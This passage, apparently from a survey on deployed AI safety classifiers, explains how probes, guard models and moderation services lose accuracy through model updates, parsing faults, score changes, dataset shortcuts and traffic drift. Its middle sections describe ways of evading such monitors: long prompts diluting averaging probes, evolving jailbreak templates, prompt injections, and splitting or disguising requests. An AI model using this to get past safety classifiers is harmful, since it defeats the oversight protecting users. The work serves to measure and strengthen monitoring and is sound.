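Quantization did little harm. Across 840 results, the median AUROC loss was between 0.002 and 0.006 depending on the method, and fewer than 2% of the probes lost 0.05 or more. Fine-tuning was much more damaging, with 43% of the probes losing at least 0.05 under LoRA and 54% under QLoRA. In both groups, about one probe in seven ended with an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable.

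The loss also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. The figures below combine all the updates, including quantization.

| Detection task | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at a 1% false positive rate | Probes losing 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
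| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Requests to refuse (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

For harmful requests, AUROC fell by only 0.024, but recall at a strict false positive rate fell by ten percentage points. Operators usually run classifiers at strict rates, so a small change in AUROC can hide a loss that matters. The recall figures are rough because each test set contained at most about 150 harmless examples, so a 1% false positive rate means flagging just one or two of them.

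The percentages don't estimate how many deployed probes would fail. All 2,520 results came from the same few models, tasks and updates, and Duan tested six fixed layers, whereas a developer would choose the layer that worked best. Part of the accuracy loss on personal information probably happened because some of the fine-tuning trained the models to remove such information from text. The updates rarely erased the information the probes were trained to detect. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy.

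Heavier retraining sometimes damages probes less. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used XSTest to train probes on four base models, then applied them unchanged to a chat model built from each base and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training the same base on 800,000 examples. The direction in activation space from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The probes' AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a separate set of prompts.

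In the reasoning models, the activations for individual prompts turned by roughly 16 to 38 degrees. This range includes the 31 degrees in the simulation by Sahoo and colleagues, so the size of the turn alone can't explain the simulated collapse. A linear probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector. An update also probably moves similar prompts in similar ways, while the simulated noise pushed each comment in its own random direction.

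The stable AUROC in Tsatsos's study is consistent with Duan's results, because Duan's most stable probes were also trained on XSTest. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) also trained probes on XSTest, then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on refusal data. Standard probes were less stable than probes that measure how closely each prompt's activations resemble those of a fixed set of example prompts.

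A classifier's threshold may stop working well even when the classifier still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. With the threshold left at its default, Tsatsos's probes on the base models flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, and those on the reasoning models flagged 38% to 68%. Shire and Kim found the same pattern.

A probe's accuracy can fall to chance when an operator replaces the guarded model with an unrelated one. Bakker and Louizos moved standard probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different developers, and the probes did no better than guessing. The two models have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per layer, so a transferred probe would run without an error message. For updates within one model family, the evidence points to a shifted threshold or a moderate loss of accuracy for most probes,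 and total failure for a minority.

### Reading the verdict

Guard models and prompted language models write their verdicts as text, and a parser has to find the verdict. WildGuard, for example, writes a short label before its verdict on a request. *Unread or Unenforced?* explains that software that reads the first generated token is reading a position where the verdict words have almost no probability, but it can still compare those tiny probabilities and return a score. To catch this, the researchers added up the probabilities of the "safe" and "unsafe" tokens at the position they read and treated any total well below 1 as a formatting failure.

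A reasoning model can run out of tokens before it gives a verdict, because the hidden text in which it reasons counts towards the limit on output tokens. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) asked OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the risk of 100 prompts with a single number. With a limit of 16 tokens, all three models used every token on reasoning and returned only empty replies. With 500 tokens, at least 99 of each model's 100 replies were valid, and the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

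The number of tokens a model needs depends on the input. For o3, Leong fitted the share of valid replies at a limit of T tokens with the curve

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − T₅₀))),

where T₅₀ is the limit at which half the replies are valid and k sets how steeply the curve rises. On simple harmless prompts T₅₀ was 46 tokens. It was 117 on harmful prompts followed by a string of characters that an algorithm had chosen to fool another classifier. The harmful prompts were also longer, so the experiment can't show whether the harm, the length or the added characters made o3 reason for longer.

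Suppose a team sets the limit at 80 tokens after trying some ordinary prompts. The fitted curve predicts that more than 99% of replies to simple harmless prompts would be valid at that limit, but the measured share for the harmful prompts was only 13%. If the parser records an empty reply as "safe", the classifier misses the other 87% of harmful prompts while appearing to work normally on everyday traffic. If the parser records it as "unsafe", recall looks excellent even though the classifier ​failed to answer for most of the harmful prompts.

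Leong found the problem through a parser of the second kind. In an early test with a limit of 16 tokens, the parser turned empty replies into 1.0, the maximum risk, so 12 of 31 models seemed to rate every prompt at about 1.0. Leong first suspected that the models' safety training was the cause. When Leong retested ten models with a limit of at least 200 tokens, all ten gave harmless prompts an average score of 0. Even with the larger limit, some returned few or no valid scores for harmful prompts. The parser also produced risk scores of 5.0 and 1945.0 for two replies, presumably because it had picked up some other number in the text.

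These models are no longer new, and current ones will need different amounts of reasoning, but any model that reasons before it answers can still run out of tokens before reaching a verdict. She and colleagues ran into this when they set gpt-oss-20B to reason at length about queries with retrieved passages. It failed to reach a verdict in about 20% of cases, and they dropped it from that experiment. If they had scored the missing verdicts as "safe", they would have recorded a large loss of recall unrelated to the model's judgement.

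Hosted services can also return missing or meaningless scores. If OpenAI's moderation check can't finish, the response may contain an error object in place of the scores, so the customer's code has to check for one before reading any numbers. Several of the service's categories, including hate and harassment, work only on text. When a customer sends an image alone, the service returns 0 for these categories, which looks the same in a log as a confident judgement that the image is harmless. A customer who tested the service on text and then launched a product that accepts images would find no hateful images, however many users sent.

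### Changes in the score scale

In its last step, the system compares the score with a threshold that someone chose using scores from an earlier test. A change in the score scale therefore changes what the system flags. Customers of a hosted service are especially exposed because the provider can replace the model without any change to their code.

OpenAI's guide warns customers that the company plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, so policies based on the scores may need recalibration. Code in the guide requests the model as "omni-moderation-latest", a name that doesn't identify a version and that OpenAI introduced with a new model in September 2024. OpenAI said in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that the new model's scores reflected the actual probability of a violation and would be "significantly more consistent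 across future moderation models". Greater consistency would make recalibration less urgent, but the current warning suggests that customers shouldn't count on it. They also can't check for it using the test results in OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*, which date from the 2024 release and don't cover later models.

The clearest example of how far scores can move is Perspective API, an older service from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates how likely a comment is to come across as rude or disrespectful. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) resubmitted the prompts in a public dataset that other researchers had scored before September 2020. With the same text and the same 0.5 threshold, the number of prompts labeled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or from 22% of the dataset to 12%. About 10,000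 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

Perspective's scores could also shift within months. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 language models on HELM, a public benchmark then about half a year old. The share of outputs scored as toxic changed for 13 models. This altered 24 positions in the ranking, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. When they rescored a method of reducing toxicity that had been published only a few months earlier, its main toxicity measure dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement that would explain such a large change, and Perspective's maintainers had said that scores might change without notice.

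A platform that blocked everything scoring above 0.5 would have blocked about half as much of the same material after the updates, even with no change in its users or its own software. This drop doesn't show that Perspective became less accurate. Its developers retrained it partly to correct biases, and perhaps some of the prompts it stopped flagging should never have been flagged.

These new scores come from a new classifier, so strictly speaking they aren't pipeline shift. But a customer who doesn't know about the retraining sees only that identical text now scores differently. The customer usually can't run the old version again, so stored scores are the only record of how it behaved. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record the date of every score and to rescore old text before comparing it with new text.

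## How live traffic differs from test data, at launch and afterwards

In the hospital study, the test data came from real patients at the same hospital a year earlier, so time was the main difference between the test and live use. Developers of safety classifiers often test on public benchmarks, synthetic conversations and attacks by paid testers, which already differ from live traffic on the first day. If these developers applied the study's formula, its time term would combine this initial mismatch with any later shift in traffic. A better test set could have revealed the mismatch before launch, but no test set can contain attacks that nobody has invented yet.

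### Probes that recognise datasets

A test can overstate a classifier's accuracy even when none of the test prompts appeared in training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect for probes that detect malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets that together contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in an e-mail, document or tool output that an AI agent reads). The harmless prompts include office e-mails and everyday questions.

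Each probe was a logistic regression on activations from the end of the user's message, and Fomin evaluated it in two ways. Five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other four, so every dataset supplies both training and test prompts. The stricter method trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. In the table, one point is 0.01 of AUROC.

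| Model the probe reads | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out | Published gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two AUROC figures for Qwen-3.5-2B actually differ by 16.9 points, which is more than rounding explains, but the pattern is the same either way. The Llama probe reached 0.997 on the official test sets that come with six of the datasets, so testing on unseen prompts from the same sources didn't expose the problem.

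Results varied a lot between datasets. The Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron office e-mails in the test when its training data included Enron e-mails, and 17.4% when it didn't. Its recall on attempts to extract a secret password fell from 99.5% to 79.4%, while its accuracy on another dataset fell by only 1.2 points. These differences are approximate because the figures being compared come from different samples of each dataset.

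The dataset a prompt comes from often reveals its label. Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's test (after merging two similar ones), six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. Suppose every training e-mail with a certain style of header is harmless. A probe can do well by giving a low score to anything with that header, without learning anything about harm. Cross-validation can't detect this, because the same pattern holds in the test e-mails. In live traffic, harmless e-mails may lack that header, and an attacker's e-mail may have it.

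The activations contain enough information for such a shortcut. Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time on the activations that the Llama probe takes as input, and 96.6% of the time on features extracted from an earlier layer.

The Enron result fits this account. Without the Enron e-mails, much of the e-mail left in the training data contains attacks, so a probe could learn to treat e-mail itself as suspicious. This explanation is an inference, but it shows how leaving out a dataset can be a harsher test than deployment, since a company launching an e-mail assistant would probably include harmless e-mails in its training data. Fomin acknowledges that the method can be too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on how the datasets compare with production traffic.

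Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap, and Fomin doesn't claim that they cause it. Five datasets with a real mixture of harmful and harmless prompts still had an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points. In a version of the probe built on more interpretable features, Fomin identified 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted as dependent on particular datasets. Removing those 14 changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information.

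Fomin also removed the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the source dataset. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect. Detection rose by 21 points on one set of e-mail attacks and fell by 34 on a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs. The same directions apparently help to identify both the source and the harm, so a developer can't remove the source information without also losing information about harm. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points. More training data may work better. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that a probe's performance gap between training data and strictly separate data narrowed as the training set grew.

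A probe that relies on format is also vulnerable to pipeline shift, because the pipeline controls much of the format. If the live pipeline strips e-mail headers, changes the markers that show who wrote what, or lays out tool calls differently, the probe loses the cues it learned. A failure caused by an unfamiliar format therefore counts as test-set mismatch if the format came from users and as pipeline shift if it came from the software.

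Fomin's results give some idea of how sensitive probes are to such details. The Llama probe normally reads the token that ends the user's message. When Fomin used a token four places later, at the end of the template text that introduces the assistant's reply, detection of one set of e-mail attacks fell from 71% to 29%, while detection of one set of plainly harmful requests rose from 43% to 65%. Fomin trained a new probe for each position, so each probe was tested at the position it was trained on. A live system that read a different position from the one used in training would introduce a mismatch, which could do more damage.

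### Length, subject and type of attack

Users can send longer prompts without changing what they ask for, and Kramár and colleagues tested how probes handle this difference. They tested many designs besides the attention probe described earlier, which missed far more long attacks than short ones. The probes below were trained only on short prompts, except where noted in the table.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
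|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens (20 heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

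The linear probe fails because it averages. If w is its weight vector and x₁ to xₙ are the activations at the n tokens, its score before adding a constant is

(1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ).

Suppose a harmful request has 500 tokens that each contribute +4, and the user surrounds it with 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that each contribute −1. The request alone would average +4. The whole prompt averages (2,000 − 900,000) / 900,500, or about −1.0, almost the same as the code alone.

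Taking the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution but gives the probe more chances to be wrong. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off an alarm, independently of the others, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would set one off 0.1% of the time and a prompt of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time. As a compromise, the short-window probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average, so one odd token is less likely to decide the result.

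These figures probably exaggerate the gap in a typical product. Kramár and colleagues built the long prompts by attaching whole code repositories to short requests. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and most live prompts are surely much shorter. But the results show that a probe can fail on almost every attack of a kind missing from its training data.

The subject of a conversation matters too. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to block information about chemical weapons and ran them on several kinds of content.

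| Content | Share refused because of the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from the MMLU exam benchmark | 1.50% |
| Users' chemistry questions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a harder science benchmark | 26.05% |

The two benchmark figures are false positive rates, and they differ by a factor of 17 even though both sets contain harmless chemistry questions. A team that tested only on MMLU would get little warning of how often the classifiers wrongly flag advanced chemists' questions. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives at the same level of protection, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't capable enough to classify difficult chemistry reliably.

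A live false positive rate is a weighted average of the rates for different kinds of harmless content:

overall rate = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₖfₖ,

where s is each kind's share of harmless traffic and f is its false positive rate. Suppose a tenth of a product's traffic resembles GPQA and the rest resembles Claude.ai. If nearly all the refused Claude.ai conversations were harmless, the overall rate would be 0.1 × 26.05% + 0.9 × 0.38%, or about 2.9%. That is nearly eight times the rate on Claude.ai, with the same classifiers and a perfect pipeline.

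Differences between test data and live traffic can also make a classifier look worse in testing than in live use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two later systems whose thresholds the developers set so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. WildChat evidently contains more content that triggers these classifiers, although differences in the pipeline may have contributed.

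Classifiers can also meet types of attack they weren't built to detect. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 27.4% of prompt injections. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found a smaller gap. Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and 54% of injections from an agent benchmark, while wrongly blocking 9% and 10% of the harmless items, respectively. The 54% is a rough estimate because the benchmark contains only 35 injections. The model's training focused on harmful content, and an injected instruction to forward someone's e-mails may contain nothing overtly harmful.

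Public test prompts can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is, because they may have been in its training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* compared accuracy on 1,300 public prompts with accuracy on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 57.2 points lower on the new prompts. Sampling error with 145 prompts is only about eight points either way, which is too small to explain the drop. But intent was explicit in the public prompts and hidden in context in the new ones, so some of the drop may come from harder prompts rather than memorised answers.

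Synthetic tests avoid memorised prompts but introduce other differences from live traffic. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) generated many of their training and test conversations with an automated attacker. In some, a language model also made up the tool responses that the guarded model received. They note that these responses can contradict earlier events in long sessions, which rarely happens with real servers. They combined these conversations with others from deployment and outside suppliers.

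### The share of harmful items

Many test sets contain roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, while harmful items are rare in live traffic. This difference has a large effect on precision, the share of flagged items that are really harmful. If π is the harmful share of traffic, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

A classifier with a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.0005), or 99.9%, on a test set where half the items are harmful. If one live item in 10,000 is harmful, a million items contain 100 harmful ones, of which the classifier catches 95, and 999,900 harmless ones, of which it flags about 1,000. Only 95 of the about 1,095 flags are correct, so precision on live traffic is about 8.7%.

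The classifier, its recall and its false positive rate haven't changed. But reviewers who expected nearly every flag to be correct would find more than nine in ten wrong, and might start looking for a software fault.

The scores also become misleading. If the classifier is well calibrated on the balanced test, an item that scores 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1 of being harmful. In live traffic the starting odds are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1, so an item with the same score has odds of 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. AUROC doesn't reveal this because it doesn't depend on the share of items that are harmful.

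To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the team would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.0095%. Confirming that rate would take more than 31,000 harmless test items without a single false alarm, because when a classifier raises no false alarms on n harmless items, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate is about 3/n.

Precision also changes after launch. If the harmful share of traffic doubled to two in 10,000, precision would rise from 8.7% to about 16%, even though the classifier was no better and users were attacking the product more. A team that compares only precision from month to month can therefore mistake a change in traffic for a change in the classifier.

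### Nine months of jailbreaks

The most direct evidence of traffic shift comes from Piet, Chow and colleagues' *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025). They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small language model on the first month of data to detect jailbreaks, then ran it unchanged on the rest. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

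Averaged over the whole test period, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Piet and colleagues then tried self-training. Each week they used the current detector to label the new prompts, added these to the training data as if the labels were correct, and trained a new detector. This cut the share of missed jailbreaks to 0.3% without any new human labels. Retraining every week on the true labels gave the same result.

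Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough that the detector still recognised most new versions and could learn from them before the next change. Self-training worked less well when the detector started with only one week of human-labelled data. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, recall was then 97.3% with weekly self-training, and 95.5% both with retraining every two months and with no retraining.

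A sudden change would be harder to handle. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from the data. Among the attacks that drew a harmful response, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A detector labels the attacks it misses as harmless, so retraining on those labels could reinforce the mistake.

All the prompts went through one offline path, so pipeline shift can't explain the rise to 5.5%. It is less clear how well this result applies to live traffic, because privacy restrictions kept the researchers from using providers' own traffic, and they built their timeline from three other sources instead.

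About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers found 76 distinct templates in archived copies of the site, but no record of how often people used them, so they simulated usage by drawing ten jailbreaks for each day. Half the draws favoured templates with the most votes, to represent novices, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to represent experienced users. They paired each template with a randomly chosen harmful question. About 900 more jailbreaks came mainly from online forums, and the harmless prompts came from WildChat.

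The templates and their approximate dates are real, so people did write new jailbreaks that the old detector missed. But how often each one appears in the simulation depends on the voting model. A typical 28-day period contains about 360 jailbreaks, so a false negative rate of 5.5% means about 20 misses. A single unfamiliar template could produce that many if it made up 7% of the simulated draws. The simulation also excludes each template until the day its votes peaked, which probably makes it arrive later and more suddenly than it did in real use.

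Nearly all the jailbreaks came from different sources than the harmless prompts, so the detector could have learned to recognise the source, which is the problem Fomin identified. That might have made its initial false negative rate of 0.2% too low. It wouldn't by itself explain the later rise, because the sources stayed the same throughout.

Live drift could also be faster than this. The study covers only reusable, single-message jailbreaks written by hand, and it assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector. It also assigned the harmful questions at random, so the subjects of the attacks couldn't change over time. The result is good evidence that a fixed detector goes out of date, but the rate of about five points in nine months is specific to this dataset.

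### The shortage of dated traffic

Newer research has done little to fill this gap. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains that a study of drift needs data with usable dates. A single snapshot can't show drift, however the researcher divides it. Dividing the data at random puts later attacks into the training set, so the test measures how well a classifier would do if its developers already knew what attackers would try next. Android malware researchers have a benchmark that covers several years. For safety classifiers, Leong tested drift detection by inserting real jailbreaks into a stream at a chosen point, without using their dates.

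Companies have timestamped traffic data but publish little of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic ran its newest system in a shadow deployment on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, the classifier scores traffic without acting on it. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, but a single figure for one month can't show a trend.

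*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) followed dated conversations with a companion chatbot over four weeks, but it didn't test a safety classifier. The researchers sorted users' messages by how vulnerable the user seemed and found no detectable change from week to week (p = 0.578), and the differences were small. The test could have missed changes within a category, such as users disclosing more, or changes that take longer than four weeks. The chatbot's responses did drift, however. If a product's classifier reads the chatbot's answers, a team could mistake such drift for a change in its users.

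Outside events can also change harmless traffic quickly. Alfano and colleagues describe October 2026, when AI models found critical vulnerabilities in widely used software and cyberattacks increased. During such a period, people who defend computer systems probably ask more questions that resemble attacks. Kramár and colleagues' short-window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts and 6.7% of harmless security requests that looked suspicious. If these security requests grew from 1% to 5% of harmless traffic, the overall false positive rate would rise by nearly a third, from about 0.76% to 1.0%, without any new kind of prompt appearing.

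### How enforcement changes the traffic

A classifier that blocks content or triggers account suspensions changes the traffic it later receives. Ötles and colleagues avoided this effect by hiding their model's scores from clinicians, and a shadow deployment avoids it the same way. Once the classifier starts to act, the traffic may no longer resemble what it scored in the shadow period.

One effect is selection, in which suspending the users a classifier catches leaves a larger share of users it misses. Suppose 100 attackers each send one harmful conversation a month. Eighty use a familiar method that the classifier catches 95% of the time, and 20 use a method it catches 20% of the time. In the first month it catches 76 + 4 = 80 conversations, so recall is 80%. The company suspends those 80 accounts, which leaves four users of the familiar method and 16 of the other. In the second month the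 classifier catches on average 3.8 + 3.2 = 7 of their 20 conversations, so recall falls to 35%.

Nobody in this example changed their behaviour, and the classifier works exactly as before. The company is also safer, because the number of missed conversations fell from 20 to 13. Successful enforcement can therefore lower recall.

If the suspended users instead return with new accounts and switch to the method that usually evades the classifier, four users will be using the familiar method and 96 the other, and the classifier will catch about 23 of 100 conversations. Recall again falls sharply, but the number missed rises from 20 to 77. To tell these two situations apart, the company needs to estimate how many harmful conversations get through, which requires labeling some of the traffic that the classifier passed.

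Attackers adapt to defences. Piet and colleagues attribute part of the drift in their data to developers training models to resist known jailbreaks, which leads attackers to look for new ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that testers got past an earlier Anthropic system by splitting requests into pieces or disguising the answers. These testers were looking for weaknesses, so their success rate is weak evidence about ordinary users.

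Adapting to a classifier can leave the attacker with worse answers. In the same work, two such disguises lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. A classifier with falling recall may still be forcing attackers to accept worse answers, and recall doesn't measure that benefit.

Harmless users also change their behavior in response to the classifier. Chemists whose questions are repeatedly refused may rephrase them, stop asking about chemistry or move to another service. If they leave, the measured false positive rate falls even though the classifier still wrongly flags chemistry questions as often as before. If they rephrase, one misunderstood question can produce several false positives. Counting users as well as messages would help a team notice either effect.

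Enforcement can also make a pipeline fault look like a shift in traffic. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of attacks when it reads the whole prompt, but the live path cuts off the end of long prompts, so the classifier misses every long attack. If 5% of attacks are long at launch, live recall is 0.95 × 90%, or 85.5%. Attackers then discover that long prompts get through, and six months later half of all attacks are long and live recall has fallen to 45%.

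If the team scored the later traffic through an offline path that kept the whole prompt, recall would be 90%. By the hospital study's method, all 45 points of the current gap are pipeline shift, and fixing the length limit would remove them. But the team would probably attribute the gap to users, because it would see a large change in traffic and no change in its software over those six months.

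## How logs and labels distort the measured accuracy

A team can detect a drop in its classifier's recall only if somebody finds the attacks the classifier missed. Nobody labels all live traffic, so teams always estimate live accuracy from a small labelled sample. Changing how they store, select or label that sample can move the estimate by tens of percentage points.

### From live traffic to an estimate

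*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of each day's views that goes to content that breaks a given policy. The system draws a random sample from the log of views, typically 10,000 to 100,000 items per policy. A language model labels each item against the written policy, and the system calculates an estimate with a 95% interval. Labels are ready within 24 hours, whereas human reviewers needed days or weeks. A team that monitors a safety classifier needs the same steps, plus a record of the classifier's decision on each item.

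The labeller sees only what the log stores. Contracts or privacy rules may keep some customers' conversations out of storage, and the accuracy estimate then excludes those customers. A log can also hide a pipeline fault. Suppose the live path cuts off the end of long prompts and the log stores the shortened text. The labeller then reads the same harmless-looking beginning as the classifier and also judges it harmless, so the misses caused by the fault are never counted. Both finding these misses and running a replay require a log of the conversation as the user and the guarded model wrote it.

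### Misses that nobody looks for

Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 harmful ones, and the classifier flags 900 of those, so its recall is 90%. If the team reviews only flagged conversations, it finds only the harmful ones that the classifier caught. The team therefore estimates recall at 100%, and would do so even if the classifier had caught only 90.

Now suppose reviewers also check a random 1% of the unflagged conversations, or about 10,000. Each of the 100 misses has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so they would find one on average. Each miss they find represents about 100 in the full traffic.

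| Misses found | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 100% | 71% to 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 100 | 90% | 62% to 99.7% |
| 2 | 18% | 200 | 82% | 55% to 97% |
| 3 | 6% | 300 | 75% | 51% to 94% |

In the top row, the sample contained no misses, but the expected number could still be as high as about 3.7. That would mean 370 misses in the traffic and a recall of 900/1,270, or 71%. If a team repeated this review every month, its measured recall could move from 100% to 82% and back by chance. To estimate recall to within about five percentage points, the team would have to review about 11% of the unflagged conversations, or 110,000 of them.

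If reviewers also check only a sample of the flagged conversations, the number of harmful conversations caught is uncertain too. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives a lower bound on recall for this case. If L is a lower bound on the number of harmful conversations in the flagged pool and U is an upper bound on the number in the unflagged pool, recall is at least L/(L + U). The confidence level for this result accounts for possible errors in both bounds.

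User reports offer an easier way to check recall. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) shows that confirmed reports put a ceiling on recall, however few people report. If a classifier caught T harmful items and reviewers later confirm C reports of items it missed, recall can't exceed T/(T + C). With 900 items caught and 40 confirmed reports, recall is at most 95.7%. The ceiling holds only if T includes harmful items that other systems removed and if reviewers apply the original policy to the original evidence. Reports may also be scarce for chatbots, because often the only person who sees a harmful answer is the one who asked for it.

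Reports arrive late, which makes recent months look better than they were. Suppose reviewers confirm 10 reports about each month's misses by the end of that month and a total of 40 within six months. The ceiling is then 98.9% for the newest month and 95.7% for one at least six months old, even if the classifier missed 100 conversations in each. A fair comparison groups reports by the date of the classifier's decision and allows the same amount of time for each month's reports to arrive.

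### Changing the sampling rule

Reviewers find more misses if they concentrate on unflagged conversations with high scores. But each miss they find then represents fewer others, and the calculation has to allow for this. Let πᵢ be the chance that the i-th missed conversation had of being selected for review. If reviewers find k misses,

estimated misses = 1/π₁ + 1/π₂ + … + 1/πₖ.

Suppose 60 of the 100 misses are among the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations, and the other 40 are scattered through the rest. Each of the three rules below requires reviewing about 10,000 conversations. The recall figures assume that reviewers find exactly the expected number of misses.

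| Unflagged conversations reviewed | Misses expected in the sample | Recall if each miss counts as 100 | Recall with correct weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of all | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10% of the top 50,000, 0.5% of the rest | 6.2 | 59% | 90% |
| 20% of the top 50,000, none of the rest | 12 | 43% | 94% |

A team that switched from the first rule to the second without changing its formula would see recall drop from 90% to 59%. Using the correct weights in the formula removes the drop, but it can't fix the third rule, which gives the 40 low-scoring misses no chance of selection. Pinterest avoids this by adding a small constant to every item's sampling weight, so that each item has some chance of selection.

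If reviewers select each conversation independently, an approximate 95% interval for the number of misses is the estimate plus or minus 1.96√V, where

V = (1 − π₁)/π₁² + … + (1 − πₖ)/πₖ².

This works only when the sample contains a good number of misses. With one miss found under the first rule, the interval runs from −95 to 295, and with none it has zero width. For counts this small, the exact method used for the earlier table is safer.

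Reviewers find six times as many misses under the second rule as under the first, but the standard error of the estimate falls by only about 7%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 40 low-scoring misses, each of which counts as 200 if a reviewer finds it. This may be a common problem, since Sandoval and Topcu note that the harmful items a classifier misses tend to be ones it confidently labelled safe. Pinterest's risk scores were more helpful. At the same labelling budget, using them made the share of violating items in the sample 6 to 11 times as high as sampling by views alone did.

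Updating the model that supplies the scores also changes the sampling. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the scores worse at separating violations from harmless content. The weighted estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but its uncertainty interval became up to 63% wider. A team can't calculate the weighted estimate later if it didn't store each item's chance of selection.

### Outcomes that blocking prevents

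Even if reviewers read every flagged conversation, they can't see how the blocked ones would have continued. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, study this "selective labels" problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. For example, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

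When a safety classifier blocks a request before the guarded model answers, reviewers can't tell whether the model would have refused anyway. Suppose the model would have refused 300 of the 900 harmful requests blocked in the earlier example, and that all 100 missed requests led to harmful answers. The classifier then caught 90% of harmful requests, but only 86% (600 of 700) of those that would have produced harmful answers without it. A team that labels blocked conversations by the request and passed ones by the answer mixes these two measures.

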